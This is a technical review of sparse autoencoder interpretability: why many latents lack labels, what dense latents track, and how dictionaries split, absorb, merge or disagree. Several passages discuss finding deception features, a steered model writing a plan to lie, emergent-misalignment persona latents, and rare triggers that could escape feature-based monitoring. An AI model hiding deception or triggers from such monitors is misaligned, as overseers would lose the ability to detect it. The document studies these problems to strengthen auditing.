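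$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If every feature is either present or absent, each needs only one latent, and the best allocation assigns the $N$ latents to the $N$ most common features. Adding latents then covers rarer features, as in the Sonnet results.

However, some features may take a range of values. A model might represent the time of the week as a position on a circle. Michaud and colleagues call such a feature a manifold. An SAE can cover the circle with a few latents, or with dozens that each cover a shorter arc, and each added latent reduces the loss a little. If the feature is active often enough, adding another latent for it can reduce the total loss more than adding the first latent for a rare feature.

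To see how much this matters, they suppose that $p_i$ falls in proportion to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss for each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that get any latent at all, $D(N)$, grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and an illustrative $\beta = 0.2$, the exponent is 0.8, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 6.3 times as many features. The effect was much stronger in one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold. There, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

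Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured the true frequencies of features or the shapes of real manifolds. Their experiments give some reason for optimism, since extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss when the points on their artificial manifolds varied in distance from the origin as well as in direction. If real manifolds are like that, common features would not take up so much of the dictionary. Otherwise, an SAE would need even more than a billion latents to capture a once-in-a-billion concept.

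### Whether dangerous features would be rare

This matters for safety only if dangerous features are among the rare ones. A proposal by Roger Grosse of Anthropic, discussed in *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, gives a reason to expect that they would be. Grosse sketched how interpretability might support the case that a highly capable model is safe to deploy, though he says none of his sketches fully succeeds. Developers would monitor "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, and withdraw the model if these activated more than a handful of times. Any such features in a model that stayed deployed would therefore be ones that rarely activate.

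Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asks how anyone would find such features, which by definition almost never activate during harmless use. An SAE generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and automated labelling needs examples of them. Researchers could use transcripts of harmful behaviour from other sources, train the dictionary on an earlier version of the model, or prompt or perturb the model to misbehave. But each method relies on the features generalising to real misbehaviour in deployment. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers could gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would struggle to be highly confident.

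One reply is that dangerous behaviour may rely on abilities that models also use in harmless tasks. To deceive someone over a long period, a model would presumably have to keep track of what that person believes, maintain a false account and avoid revealing the truth. Models also do these things when they write fiction or play games, so the features involved should occur often enough for the dictionary to learn latents for them. Goldowsky-Dill suggests that a "deception" feature learned from a model playing a shady car salesman might also activate when the model assures a user that backdoored code is safe, but says that researchers would need to test this conjecture.

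Some experimental evidence supports the general idea that harmful behaviour uses ordinary parts. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responds to secrecy and discretion in everyday text. When they set it to five times its usual maximum, Claude wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. This shows that an ordinary latent can produce deceptive behaviour when someone forces it on, but not that a model would use the latent when deceiving people without this intervention.

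Other evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes it misbehave much more broadly. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* trained SAEs on a Llama and a Qwen model before this kind of training. Features for villains and gaslighting were among those that later became stronger, so the harmful training had amplified features that the dictionary already contained. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that latents for misaligned personas could steer a model towards or away from misalignment. However, these models were not keeping up a long deception.

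*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* examined a case closer to this concern, a model that researchers had trained to be deceptive. It found 43 latents whose activity differed between responses that concealed something and responses that confessed it. The deceptive training created some of these differences and amplified others that already existed. The signal disappeared when the study averaged activity over whole conversations instead of only the model's responses.

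These experiments make it less likely that a complicated dangerous ability would leave no trace in a dictionary. They are less reassuring about triggers. A model could have a common, well-labelled latent for secrecy but no latent for the rare phrase that makes it start lying. Until someone used the phrase, the secrecy latent would activate only on harmless text, such as spy novels or plans for a surprise party, and its label would give no reason for concern.

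### Variables that mean nothing outside the model

The arguments from rarity suggest that, with enough text and computation, researchers could find and label every feature. Lewis Smith (2024), who was working on SAEs at Google DeepMind, doubts this in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith thinks there is good evidence that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, which is the weak version of the hypothesis. But he thinks this evidence is little reason to believe the strong version, in which networks represent all or nearly all of their features this way.

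The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong version with another assumption, that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. If both are true, a large enough catalogue of labelled directions completely describes the model. Smith thought few researchers would defend the hypothesis if it were stated explicitly, but that much research relied on it, including plans for enumerative safety.

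Smith's main example against the second assumption is a loop counter. A program that repeats an operation ten times uses a variable to count the repetitions. The variable is a real part of the program, because changing it would make the program stop too early or too late, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output.

Suppose a language model had a variable like this, with one direction active on the third repetition of some internal procedure. The passages that activate it might include a chess problem, a question about tax and a line of Python. A labelling model would find nothing the passages have in common, and giving it more passages wouldn't help. The researcher would first have to understand the procedure. The latent would have a low label score because labelling methods infer its meaning from the text, not because it is noise or unimportant.

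Smith doesn't claim to have found such an internal variable. The closest known cases, latents for the *n*th item in a list, track something visible in the text. The context-binding latents in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) are at most loosely similar. Smith argues that ruling out internal variables altogether would require a very strong claim, that language models are limited to shallow computations.

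Some informal evidence suggests a related problem, which is that a latent's label can miss its function. While studying how small models handle relative clauses, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but their top-activating passages suggested something more specific. A label based on those passages would describe the passages well but miss what the latent does in the circuit. If this is common, some labelled latents also have functions nobody has identified.

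Smith also questions whether everything a model computes has a corresponding feature. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations. Some part of the system represents the chosen move, but perhaps no part represents the reason for it. Smith follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in calling such knowledge tacit. If a model pursued a goal tacitly, a complete and perfectly labelled list of its features could omit that goal. The list would also omit any computation that runs through the reconstruction error.

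This weakens Olah's estimate of how many features are missing because, as Smith points out, inferring a feature from each fact a model can recall is valid only if models must represent their knowledge as directions. But the completeness claim is doubtful either way. If models must represent knowledge this way, the San Francisco argument suggests that current dictionaries lack most features, and if they need not, even a dictionary with every feature might not describe the whole computation. The claim is most plausible if models store a manageable number of explicit parts and build everything else by combining them, but nobody has shown that they do.

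Smith's case is mostly conceptual and hard to test. A reader asked how any experiment could distinguish a model that doesn't work through directions from one whose directions people can't interpret. Smith suggested looking for a structure that clearly does something in the model but doesn't fit the hypothesis, and cited multi-dimensional features as evidence against the simplest version. Smith also thought the strong version of the hypothesis predicts that a wide enough, well-tuned SAE will settle on one definite set of features, but knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

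In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong", and that the view had become much less common among researchers. Smith considers it more defensible to say that models work mainly with directions, which people may or may not be able to understand, but remains sceptical of that too. This weaker claim isn't enough for enumerative safety, which requires that someone can understand the entries.

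## The view that unlabelled latents are mostly structural bookkeeping

An unlabelled latent doesn't undermine a claim that a feature is absent if researchers can show that the latent only does something harmless, such as tracking a token's position. On a more optimistic view, many unlabelled latents are like this, especially dense ones, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. A model needs some information on nearly every token, such as the token's position in the sentence or the model's confidence in its next-word prediction. A labelling model would fail to identify a meaning for latents that carry this information because they are active almost everywhere.

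The usual tests of labels also work poorly for these latents. Detection scoring measures how well a label predicts whether a latent is active anywhere in a passage. If a latent is active on 10% of tokens, spread evenly, it will be active somewhere in about 97% of 32-token passages, so there is very little variation to predict. Real dense latents often activate in long runs, which lowers that figure but doesn't remove the problem.

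### Whether dense latents come from the model

Most of the evidence for this view comes from *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, by Xiaoqing Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues. They first checked whether dense latents reflect something in the model or are a by-product of training the SAE. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, and found the subspace that its dense latents span. Then they set the part of each activation in that subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents.

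With dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still learned many. Longer training didn't remove dense latents, since their number levelled off within about the first 100,000 steps.

If the training method made some latents dense regardless of the data, new dense latents should have appeared after the old ones' subspace was removed. So some signals in the activations probably do vary on a large share of tokens. The control is imperfect because it matches the number of latents removed but not the amount of activity they carry. The experiment is also stronger evidence about the subspace than about any one latent in it. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random starts find the same dense subspace but fill it with different latents.

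The dense latents also have an unusual geometry, in that most of them come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with a score for each latent $i$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is the latent's row of the encoder matrix, which determines when it activates, and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. If another latent has a nearly opposite encoder row and decoder direction, both cosines are close to −1 and the score is close to 1. Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but the team found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also held in another layer of Gemma 2 2B, in GPT-2, and with a different type of SAE.

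An SAE learns these pairs because a latent's activation can't be negative, so one latent can represent only one side of a line. If the model uses a direction for a quantity that is sometimes high and sometimes low, the SAE needs two latents to cover it. The workshop paper adds that the two latents in a pair are never active together. A pair is therefore better understood as one quantity than as two concepts, and a label such as "active on legal terms" is the wrong kind of description for a quantity.

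### Position, word type and first letters

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automated test for each class. They used one Gemma Scope dictionary for each layer, with about 16,000 latents in each dictionary.

| Class | What it appears to track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4, in either direction |
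| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word type predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75 |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Nullspace | In some cases, the model's confidence | More than 0.2 of its encoder vector lies in the ten directions that least affect the next-token scores |
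| Context-binding | The current topic of the text | When steering changes the topic, it does so in the predicted direction more than 75% of the time |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine with that direction above 0.75 |

The position latents are the clearest case of structural bookkeeping. The team ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and compared each latent's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Latents for sentences and paragraphs are common before layer 10, and latents for position in the whole text occur throughout the model. When the team inserted line breaks for formatting only, the paragraph latents did not respond to them, which suggests that they track real paragraphs rather than just line-break characters.

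Meaningful-word latents are less clear-cut. Individual parts of speech predicted their activity poorly, so the team merged nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one group. Many dense latents in early layers then reached an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. Because this predictor is binary, an AUC of 0.8 means that its accuracy is 80% when active and inactive tokens are weighted equally, and something else must explain the other 20%.

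Alphabet latents, for example, have a clear function that their activating text wouldn't reveal. One of them is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with "r". Because it relates to the next token, the passages that activate it need not contain any particular letter. At layer 25 the team found 114 alphabet latents, of which 21 are dense, making up a fifth of all dense latents in that layer. The other 93 are active less often and are often more specific, such as one for tokens beginning with "br" that is active on 0.6% of tokens.

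An auditor could reasonably set these three classes aside. A harmful behaviour might still depend on position, for instance by appearing only after a certain length of text, but the dangerous part would then be whatever uses the position signal to produce it.

### Directions that set the model's confidence

Nullspace latents seemed especially hard to explain before this work. The passages that activate them have no obvious pattern, and the latents mostly promote junk tokens that the model rarely saw in training. Explaining them requires examining the model's last step.

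To choose the next token, the model first rescales its final residual vector $x$ to a standard size, then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Leaving out a learned adjustment to each coordinate, the scores are

$$W_U\,\frac{x}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Some directions in the residual stream hardly affect the result of multiplying by $W_U$. Split $x$ into a part $n$ along those directions and a perpendicular part $c$ that contains everything else. Since $W_U n$ is close to zero, the scores are approximately

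$$\frac{W_U\,c}{\sqrt{(\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert n \rVert^2)/d}}$$

$n$ no longer appears in the numerator, but it is still in the denominator. If the model makes $n$ larger, all scores shrink by the same factor. Their order stays the same, but the probabilities move closer together, so the model becomes less confident.

Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 4 and 2. The first has a probability of about 88%. If $n$ grows until $r$ has doubled, the scores become 2 and 1, and the first token's probability falls to about 73%. The first token is still the most likely, but the model's prediction is less certain.

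Sun and colleagues tested whether Gemma 2 2B uses the directions this way. They held the residual stream constant along a latent's direction, which removes the information it carries, and measured the entropy of the model's predictions (how spread out the probabilities are). For one pair of latents at layer 25, the entropy fell, so the model became more confident. When the team also held the rescaling factor $r$ at its original value, most of the effect disappeared. The pair's activity also correlates strongly with entropy in normal use. These results are good evidence for the mechanism, at least for this pair.

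Only 0.4% of the latents at layer 25 pass the nullspace test, but three quarters of those are dense. These make up 40% of the layer's dense latents, so they don't account for the whole class. Sun and colleagues found that some of the nullspace latents they tested had almost no effect on entropy. They suggest that these may be related to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

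Latents that carry a confidence signal matter somewhat to safety, but they are poor candidates for a hidden goal or a plan to deceive. Shrinking every score equally can't move a harmful token above a harmless one in the ranking. It can still affect which token is chosen, because developers usually sample from the probabilities instead of always taking the top token. In the example above, the second token's chance rises from 12% to 27%. A confidence signal could also be useful to an auditor, who may want to know whether a model that sounds certain is certain.

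### Latents whose content changes with the text

Context-binding latents are harder to dismiss as bookkeeping. They are most common in the middle layers, where they stay active over long stretches of text. In a pair of these latents, activity tends to switch from one to the other when the subject changes. One pair at layer 12 seems to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

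Labels for these latents depend on where the examples come from. Sun and colleagues showed a language model five passages at a time and asked it to describe one latent. When all five came from the same text, the model gave specific descriptions, including one about a particular series of novels and one about totalitarian ideologies. Its descriptions were vague when the passages came from different texts, such as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

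To test whether the model uses these directions, the team gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of text and let it write a continuation. They then generated two more continuations, each time steering the residual stream towards one latent of the pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages that had activated the first latent or the second, or whether this was unclear. When steering changed the verdict, it usually did so in the predicted direction. For one pair at layer 13, this happened 81.5% of the time.

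For the 11 best-performing pairs, the judge answered "unclear" in about 2 to 5% of cases when the comparison passages came from the same text as the prompt, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues think the latents may work like registers in a computer, which hold whatever value the program is using at the moment. They admit that the experiment doesn't prove this, and that the latents might instead represent something general and abstract that people find hard to recognise.

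Part of the gap is also expected for any latent, because a continuation of a text about casinos will resemble other passages about casinos more than passages about healthcare. Running the same test on ordinary latents with stable labels would show how much of the gap is specific to this class.

If the register account is right, it creates a problem for an inventory, because "holds the current topic" would correctly describe the latent's job without saying what the latent contains. If a model were writing code and hiding a flaw from the user, the latent that held casinos in one text might hold something about concealment. Nobody has observed this, but the evidence doesn't rule it out. An auditor would need to check a register every time the model runs, but can permanently dismiss a latent that only tracks position.

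The same problem would affect labelled latents. If the passages shown to a labelling model happened to come mostly from similar texts, the model might give a register a specific, confident label that was true only in those texts.

### Massive activations and the latents they use up

The principal-component class is the least informative. Sun and colleagues found that one opposed pair of latents consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction in which a layer's activations vary most. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, a workshop paper, had also linked dense latents to the main directions of variance. But a latent's direction doesn't explain what it does, and Sun and colleagues couldn't readily interpret this pair. The pair persisted when the dictionary's size or sparsity changed.

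Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, described such a direction in more detail across ten models. Language models produce enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often including the first. Researchers call these values massive activations and connect them with attention sinks. They are so large that the first principal component alone accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers Delisle and Tan studied.

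Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents per token. On tokens with massive activations, which make up 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2 and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with a single direction, PC1.

One latent pointing along PC1 would have been enough. But a TopK SAE pays nothing for using more latents as long as it stays within its limit. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ a direction perpendicular to it, and take two latents

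$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

When both latents are equally active, their $u$ parts cancel and only $v$ remains. To produce a vector $a v$, each needs an activation of $a/(2\cos\theta)$. Any $\theta$ below 90° works, so infinitely many pairs of latents can build the same vector, and SAEs trained from different initializations end up with different pairs.

These fragments look important when researchers test them individually. Switching off one of the two latents gives a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$. At $\theta = 80°$ that is about $8.3a^2$, whereas switching off both gives an error of only $a^2$. The error is larger with one latent off because the $u$ part of the other no longer cancels. Delisle and Tan found evidence of this in real SAEs. In four of the most affected models, removing only the parts of important latents that lie outside PC1 reproduced 88 to 100%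 of the damage from removing the latents completely.

Their remedy, called a bypass, is to subtract PC1 from the activations, train the SAE on the rest, and add PC1 back afterwards. They labelled the 100 most important latents in each dictionary and tested how well the labels predicted activity, again with 0.5 as chance. In GPT-2 the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.73 with one labelling model and from 0.67 to 0.72 with another. In Pythia-1.4B the corresponding increases were from 0.55 to 0.73 and from 0.67 to 0.74. Scores for 100 randomly chosen latents barely changed. This is some of the best support for the optimistic view, because influential latents that are nearly impossible to label would worry any auditor, and many of those in these models turned out to be fragments of one known direction.

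PC1 itself also behaves like bookkeeping. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on the activations to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions. Removing PC1 changed the classifiers' average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in each of eight models. Yet the models do depend on PC1. Fixing it at its average value raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61. Using its average value *at each token position* instead returned the loss to 2.60, and restored nearly all the performance of GPT-2 and both Gemma 2 models. In these four models, almost everything useful about PC1 seems to follow from a token's position. That isn't true of Qwen-2.5-7B, whose loss was still 4.44 after the same substitution, against 2.58 normally.

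The remedy doesn't help every model; the label scores of important latents fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma 2 models never had the problem severely, and Gemma 2 2B had two latents closely aligned with PC1 where other models had mostly fragments. Those two resemble the pair that Sun and colleagues found, but they may not be the same. Excluding special tokens, such as the one marking the start of a text, reduces PC1's share of the variance in Gemma 2 2B from 77% to 15%, so the leading direction depends on which tokens a study includes.

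Massive activations can also hide how much of the rest a dictionary misses. If the SAE copies PC1 almost perfectly, and PC1 has a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside PC1}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1 - w_1}$$

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B left only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1). The bypass reduced the 33% to 22%, and in the other models the improvement was below 5%. Among published suites, the error outside PC1 is typically about 2.1 times the reported figure in Gemma Scope 2 and nearly equal to it in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. So even when researchers handle PC1 separately, the dictionary fails to capture much of the ordinary activity.

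### How much of the remainder the view covers

Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents, nearly all of them in one model with 2 billion parameters. Even that may be an overestimate, because a latent can pass a test without being explained. A latent can count as a nullspace latent without affecting entropy, and the principal-component class has no explanation of its own. The team also suspects that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of rarer features. If so, a dense latent that seems to track position could also weakly reflect some of those features.

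Dense latents are also a small part of any dictionary. If 21 latents are a fifth of the dense ones at layer 25, there are about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of the 16,384. In the dictionary of the same width that Paulo and colleagues scored on Gemma 2 9B, about a quarter of the latents, or roughly 4,100, had detection scores below 0.6. If the two dictionaries are similar, dense latents are less than 3% of the unlabelled ones. Their share of the activity is much larger, because 105 latents that are each active on more than 10% of tokens add more than 10 active latents to an average token. The bookkeeping view could therefore explain much of the unlabelled activity but almost none of the unlabelled latents.

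The same explanations work for some rarer latents. Most alphabet latents at layer 25 aren't dense, and neither are many of the fragments of PC1. In Pythia-1.4B, about 70 latents are at least slightly aligned with PC1, but on average only three of them are active at once, so at most 30 can be active on more than 10% of tokens.

But these classes seem to cover few latents. The alphabet and nullspace tests use only the weights, so they work on any latent, however rarely it activates. Across the whole dictionary at layer 25, the alphabet test picks out 114 latents and the nullspace test about 65, which is about 1% of the total. The great majority of rare latents must do something else. Many have good labels, but there is little reason to assume that those without are bookkeeping. The argument for dense latents, that a model needs some information all the time, can't explain a latent that activates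 once in a million tokens. Rare latents without good labels are also the ones that matter most to anyone worried about a rare trigger.

### What happens when training penalises dense latents

Some developers have tried to get rid of dense latents instead of explaining them. The usual sparsity penalty doesn't discourage them, because it depends only on the average number of active latents. One latent active on 30% of tokens costs as much as 30 latents active on 1% each. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. If latent $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, the penalty is proportional to

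$$\sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. The team tried this on one layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Average label scores showed no clear pattern when every latent counted equally, but tended to improve over the standard version of the same SAE when the team weighted latents by how often they were active.

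However, the team wasn't sure that this was progress. The model hasn't changed, so any signal from the dense latents is still in the activations, and the penalty may just lead the SAE to split it across several latents. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent active on 30% of tokens incurs a penalty of $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$, while three latents that are each active on a different 10% incur a total of $3 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.6$. Splitting the latent halves the penalty without changing the number of active latents per token. Smith and colleagues warned that the result might be several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". A reader objected that dense latents might belong to a subspace the model really uses, in which case splitting them would make the dictionary less faithful. A team member replied that something like this was quite plausible.

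McDougall and colleagues used a version of this penalty for Gemma Scope 2 but don't report where the signals went. Some of the activity could be in the reconstruction error, which would fit the slightly worse reconstruction in the earlier experiment. The constant offset could absorb whatever doesn't vary between tokens, but not a quantity like position or confidence. The rest would have to be in latents that are active less often. Since rarer latents score slightly better on labels in Gemma 3 1B, splitting a signal among them might improve the average score without anyone understanding the signal better.

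Delisle and Tan added a different penalty, on the size of the activations, to SAEs for GPT-2. The number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from about 65 to about 1,300, while the average number of active latents and the reconstruction error outside PC1 each changed by less than 1%. Those two standard measures would therefore not have revealed that the direction had spread over more latents. If the frequency penalty has a similar effect, the position and confidence signals in Gemma 3 may be spread over many latents whose labels describe something else.

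## The view that the dictionary and its labels create much of the remainder

A third view is that the dictionary and its labels create much of the remainder. For example, penalising dense latents changes the dictionary but not the model, and may only spread the same signals over more latents. An unlabelled latent may be a by-product of SAE training, or it may have a clear pattern that the labelling model missed. Labelled latents are also open to doubt, because a training objective that produces meaningless latents can also produce plausible ones that don't match the model's features.

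### Splitting, absorption and merging

The San Francisco latent split into eleven narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give another example, a latent for base64, which is a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary it split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In each example, the smaller and larger dictionaries were trained on the same model.

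Absorption causes a general latent to miss some of the inputs it should activate on. In the standard example, from *A is for Absorption* (2024), a latent for words starting with S doesn't activate on the word "short" because a separate latent for "short" activates instead. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$, each with strength 1, so that the activation on "short" is $u + v$. Two accurate latents would each need an activation of 1, for a total sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent pointing along $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The SAE therefore gets a lower penalty when the general latent is inactive on "short".

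*A is for Absorption* reproduced this with four artificial features. An SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another.

A labelling model would probably still describe the general latent as "words starting with S", and the label would score well because "short" is a small share of those words. A gap like this would matter more in a latent that auditors rely on. If a dictionary had one latent for deception and a narrower one for deceiving auditors, the general latent might fail to activate when the model deceives auditors.

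Merging combines several features in one latent, as in the earlier "red triangle" example. In a similar example from Leask and colleagues, an SAE with nine latents learns one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, such as "blue square", although six would be enough to represent each colour and shape separately.

Training can also merge unrelated features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) analyses a case with two features and two latents, in which one latent responds to both features and the other never activates. A better solution exists, but changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lead to it, so training can get stuck. The inactive latent doesn't recover by itself either, because a ReLU passes no training signal to a latent that is off (*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*).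 The passages that activate the merged latent would have two unrelated themes, so a labelling model might well find no pattern in them.

### Failures that the objective rewards

Better training would not remove all of these problems, because even an optimal dictionary has some of them. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. One rules out a latent that is active only when another latent is active, unless the two point in the same direction. All labradors are dogs, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both an accurate "dog" latent and an accurate "labrador" latent. It can have a latent for each breed, which is splitting, or a "dog" latent that is inactive on labradors, which is absorption. The lack of a general "dog" latent in a dictionary is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a general "dog"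 feature.

Splitting also has no natural end. If two latents are active on the same activation, a new latent that points at that activation can replace both at a lower sparsity penalty. With unlimited latents, the optimal dictionary can give every activation its own latent, although activations that lie on the same ray from the constant offset can share one. Real dictionaries are far too small for this, but the result undermines one proposed test of whether models store all their features as directions. The test checks whether wide SAEs settle on a definite set of features, and an SAE could keep splitting even if the model did have a definite set.

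A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily pick up every feature, either. The sparsity penalty makes an SAE omit features weaker than $\lambda/2$. Dorrell's result implies that adding latents doesn't help, because new latents stop reducing the loss once no activation has a reconstruction error longer than $\lambda/2$.

Dorrell checked the first condition on an SAE for GPT-2, using about 14 million pairs drawn from 3,700 sufficiently active latents. No pair violated it on text like the SAE's training data, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one latent that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary web text responded to nested indentation in code. A label that accurately described the latent on web text would have been wrong for the code. The theory assumes an ideal encoder, which real SAEs don't have, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

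In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion for SAEs without a sparsity penalty. Their analysis guarantees full recovery only when features are so sparse that two are almost never active together. In one of their examples, a model stores three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120° apart. When the features have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE outputs 0.3, 0 and 0.

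The SAE is not the only cause of this. Three directions 120° apart cancel when they are equally strong, so strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce the same vector as 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Neither a dictionary nor a later layer that reads only this vector could distinguish the two cases. It is unclear whether the third feature should count as missing from the dictionary or lost by the model.

The theory of these failures is not settled. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* also derives merging and splitting from the objective, but it attributes absorption to the order in which the SAE selects directions, since each choice changes what is left to explain. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) tested a prediction that an SAE would be forced to merge nested features, such as dogs and labradors. This never happened in 200 runs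 on artificial data, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. The SAEs still matched only 0.42% of the true features, although they reconstructed the data almost as well as possible, and they used roughly ten times as many latents per input as there were active features.

### Dictionaries that disagree with each other

If SAEs recovered a model's own features, a larger dictionary should contain the same features as a smaller one, plus any that the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues tested this on eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and on two Gemma Scope dictionaries. They call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units don't break down further.

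Some latents from a larger dictionary reduced the reconstruction error when added to a smaller one, so the smaller dictionary had lacked their information. The 1,536-latent dictionary has 657 latents with no close match in the 768-latent one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". Where that latent is active, the smaller dictionary's squared error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. Other latents increased the error, because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information but divided it up differently.

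The team then trained a second SAE on the latent directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary to see whether the latents could be broken into parts. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts explain only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from exact. It also doesn't prove that GPT-2 has no Einstein feature, because a model could have a separate direction for Einstein that lies close to the directions for related concepts.

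Dictionaries of the same size also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each latent with one counterpart in the other dictionary, and counted the two as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both their encoder directions and their decoder directions. Dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on Pythia 160M, a small model, shared 42% of their latents, while dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Larger dictionaries generally shared a smaller fraction. Every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so comparing them would not show how much the latents depend on the seed.

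Latents that appear in one dictionary but not another are often easy to label. One of them responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label has a detection score of 0.865. Its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary has a cosine similarity of about 0.1. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each, or roughly 11,500, had no match in any of the other eight. A researcher who labeled any one of these dictionaries would therefore have missed many interpretable latents found in the others.

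Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer the best defence against this criticism. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent recurred. About 52% of latents had a close match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. Switching off stable latents harmed the model's predictions much more than switching off unstable ones, even when the team switched off four times as many unstable latents to make up for their being active less often. Labels for unstable latents also tended to describe superficial patterns, such as fragments of words.

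Together, the unstable latents cover much the same subspace in every dictionary, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this artificially by placing 20 of 100 features in a single plane. The SAEs reliably recovered the other 80, but a latent for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Each SAE's latents covered the plane but divided it up differently. If many unlabelled latents are like this, it is a mistake to look for a separate meaning in each, but researchers still have to explain the plane's function.

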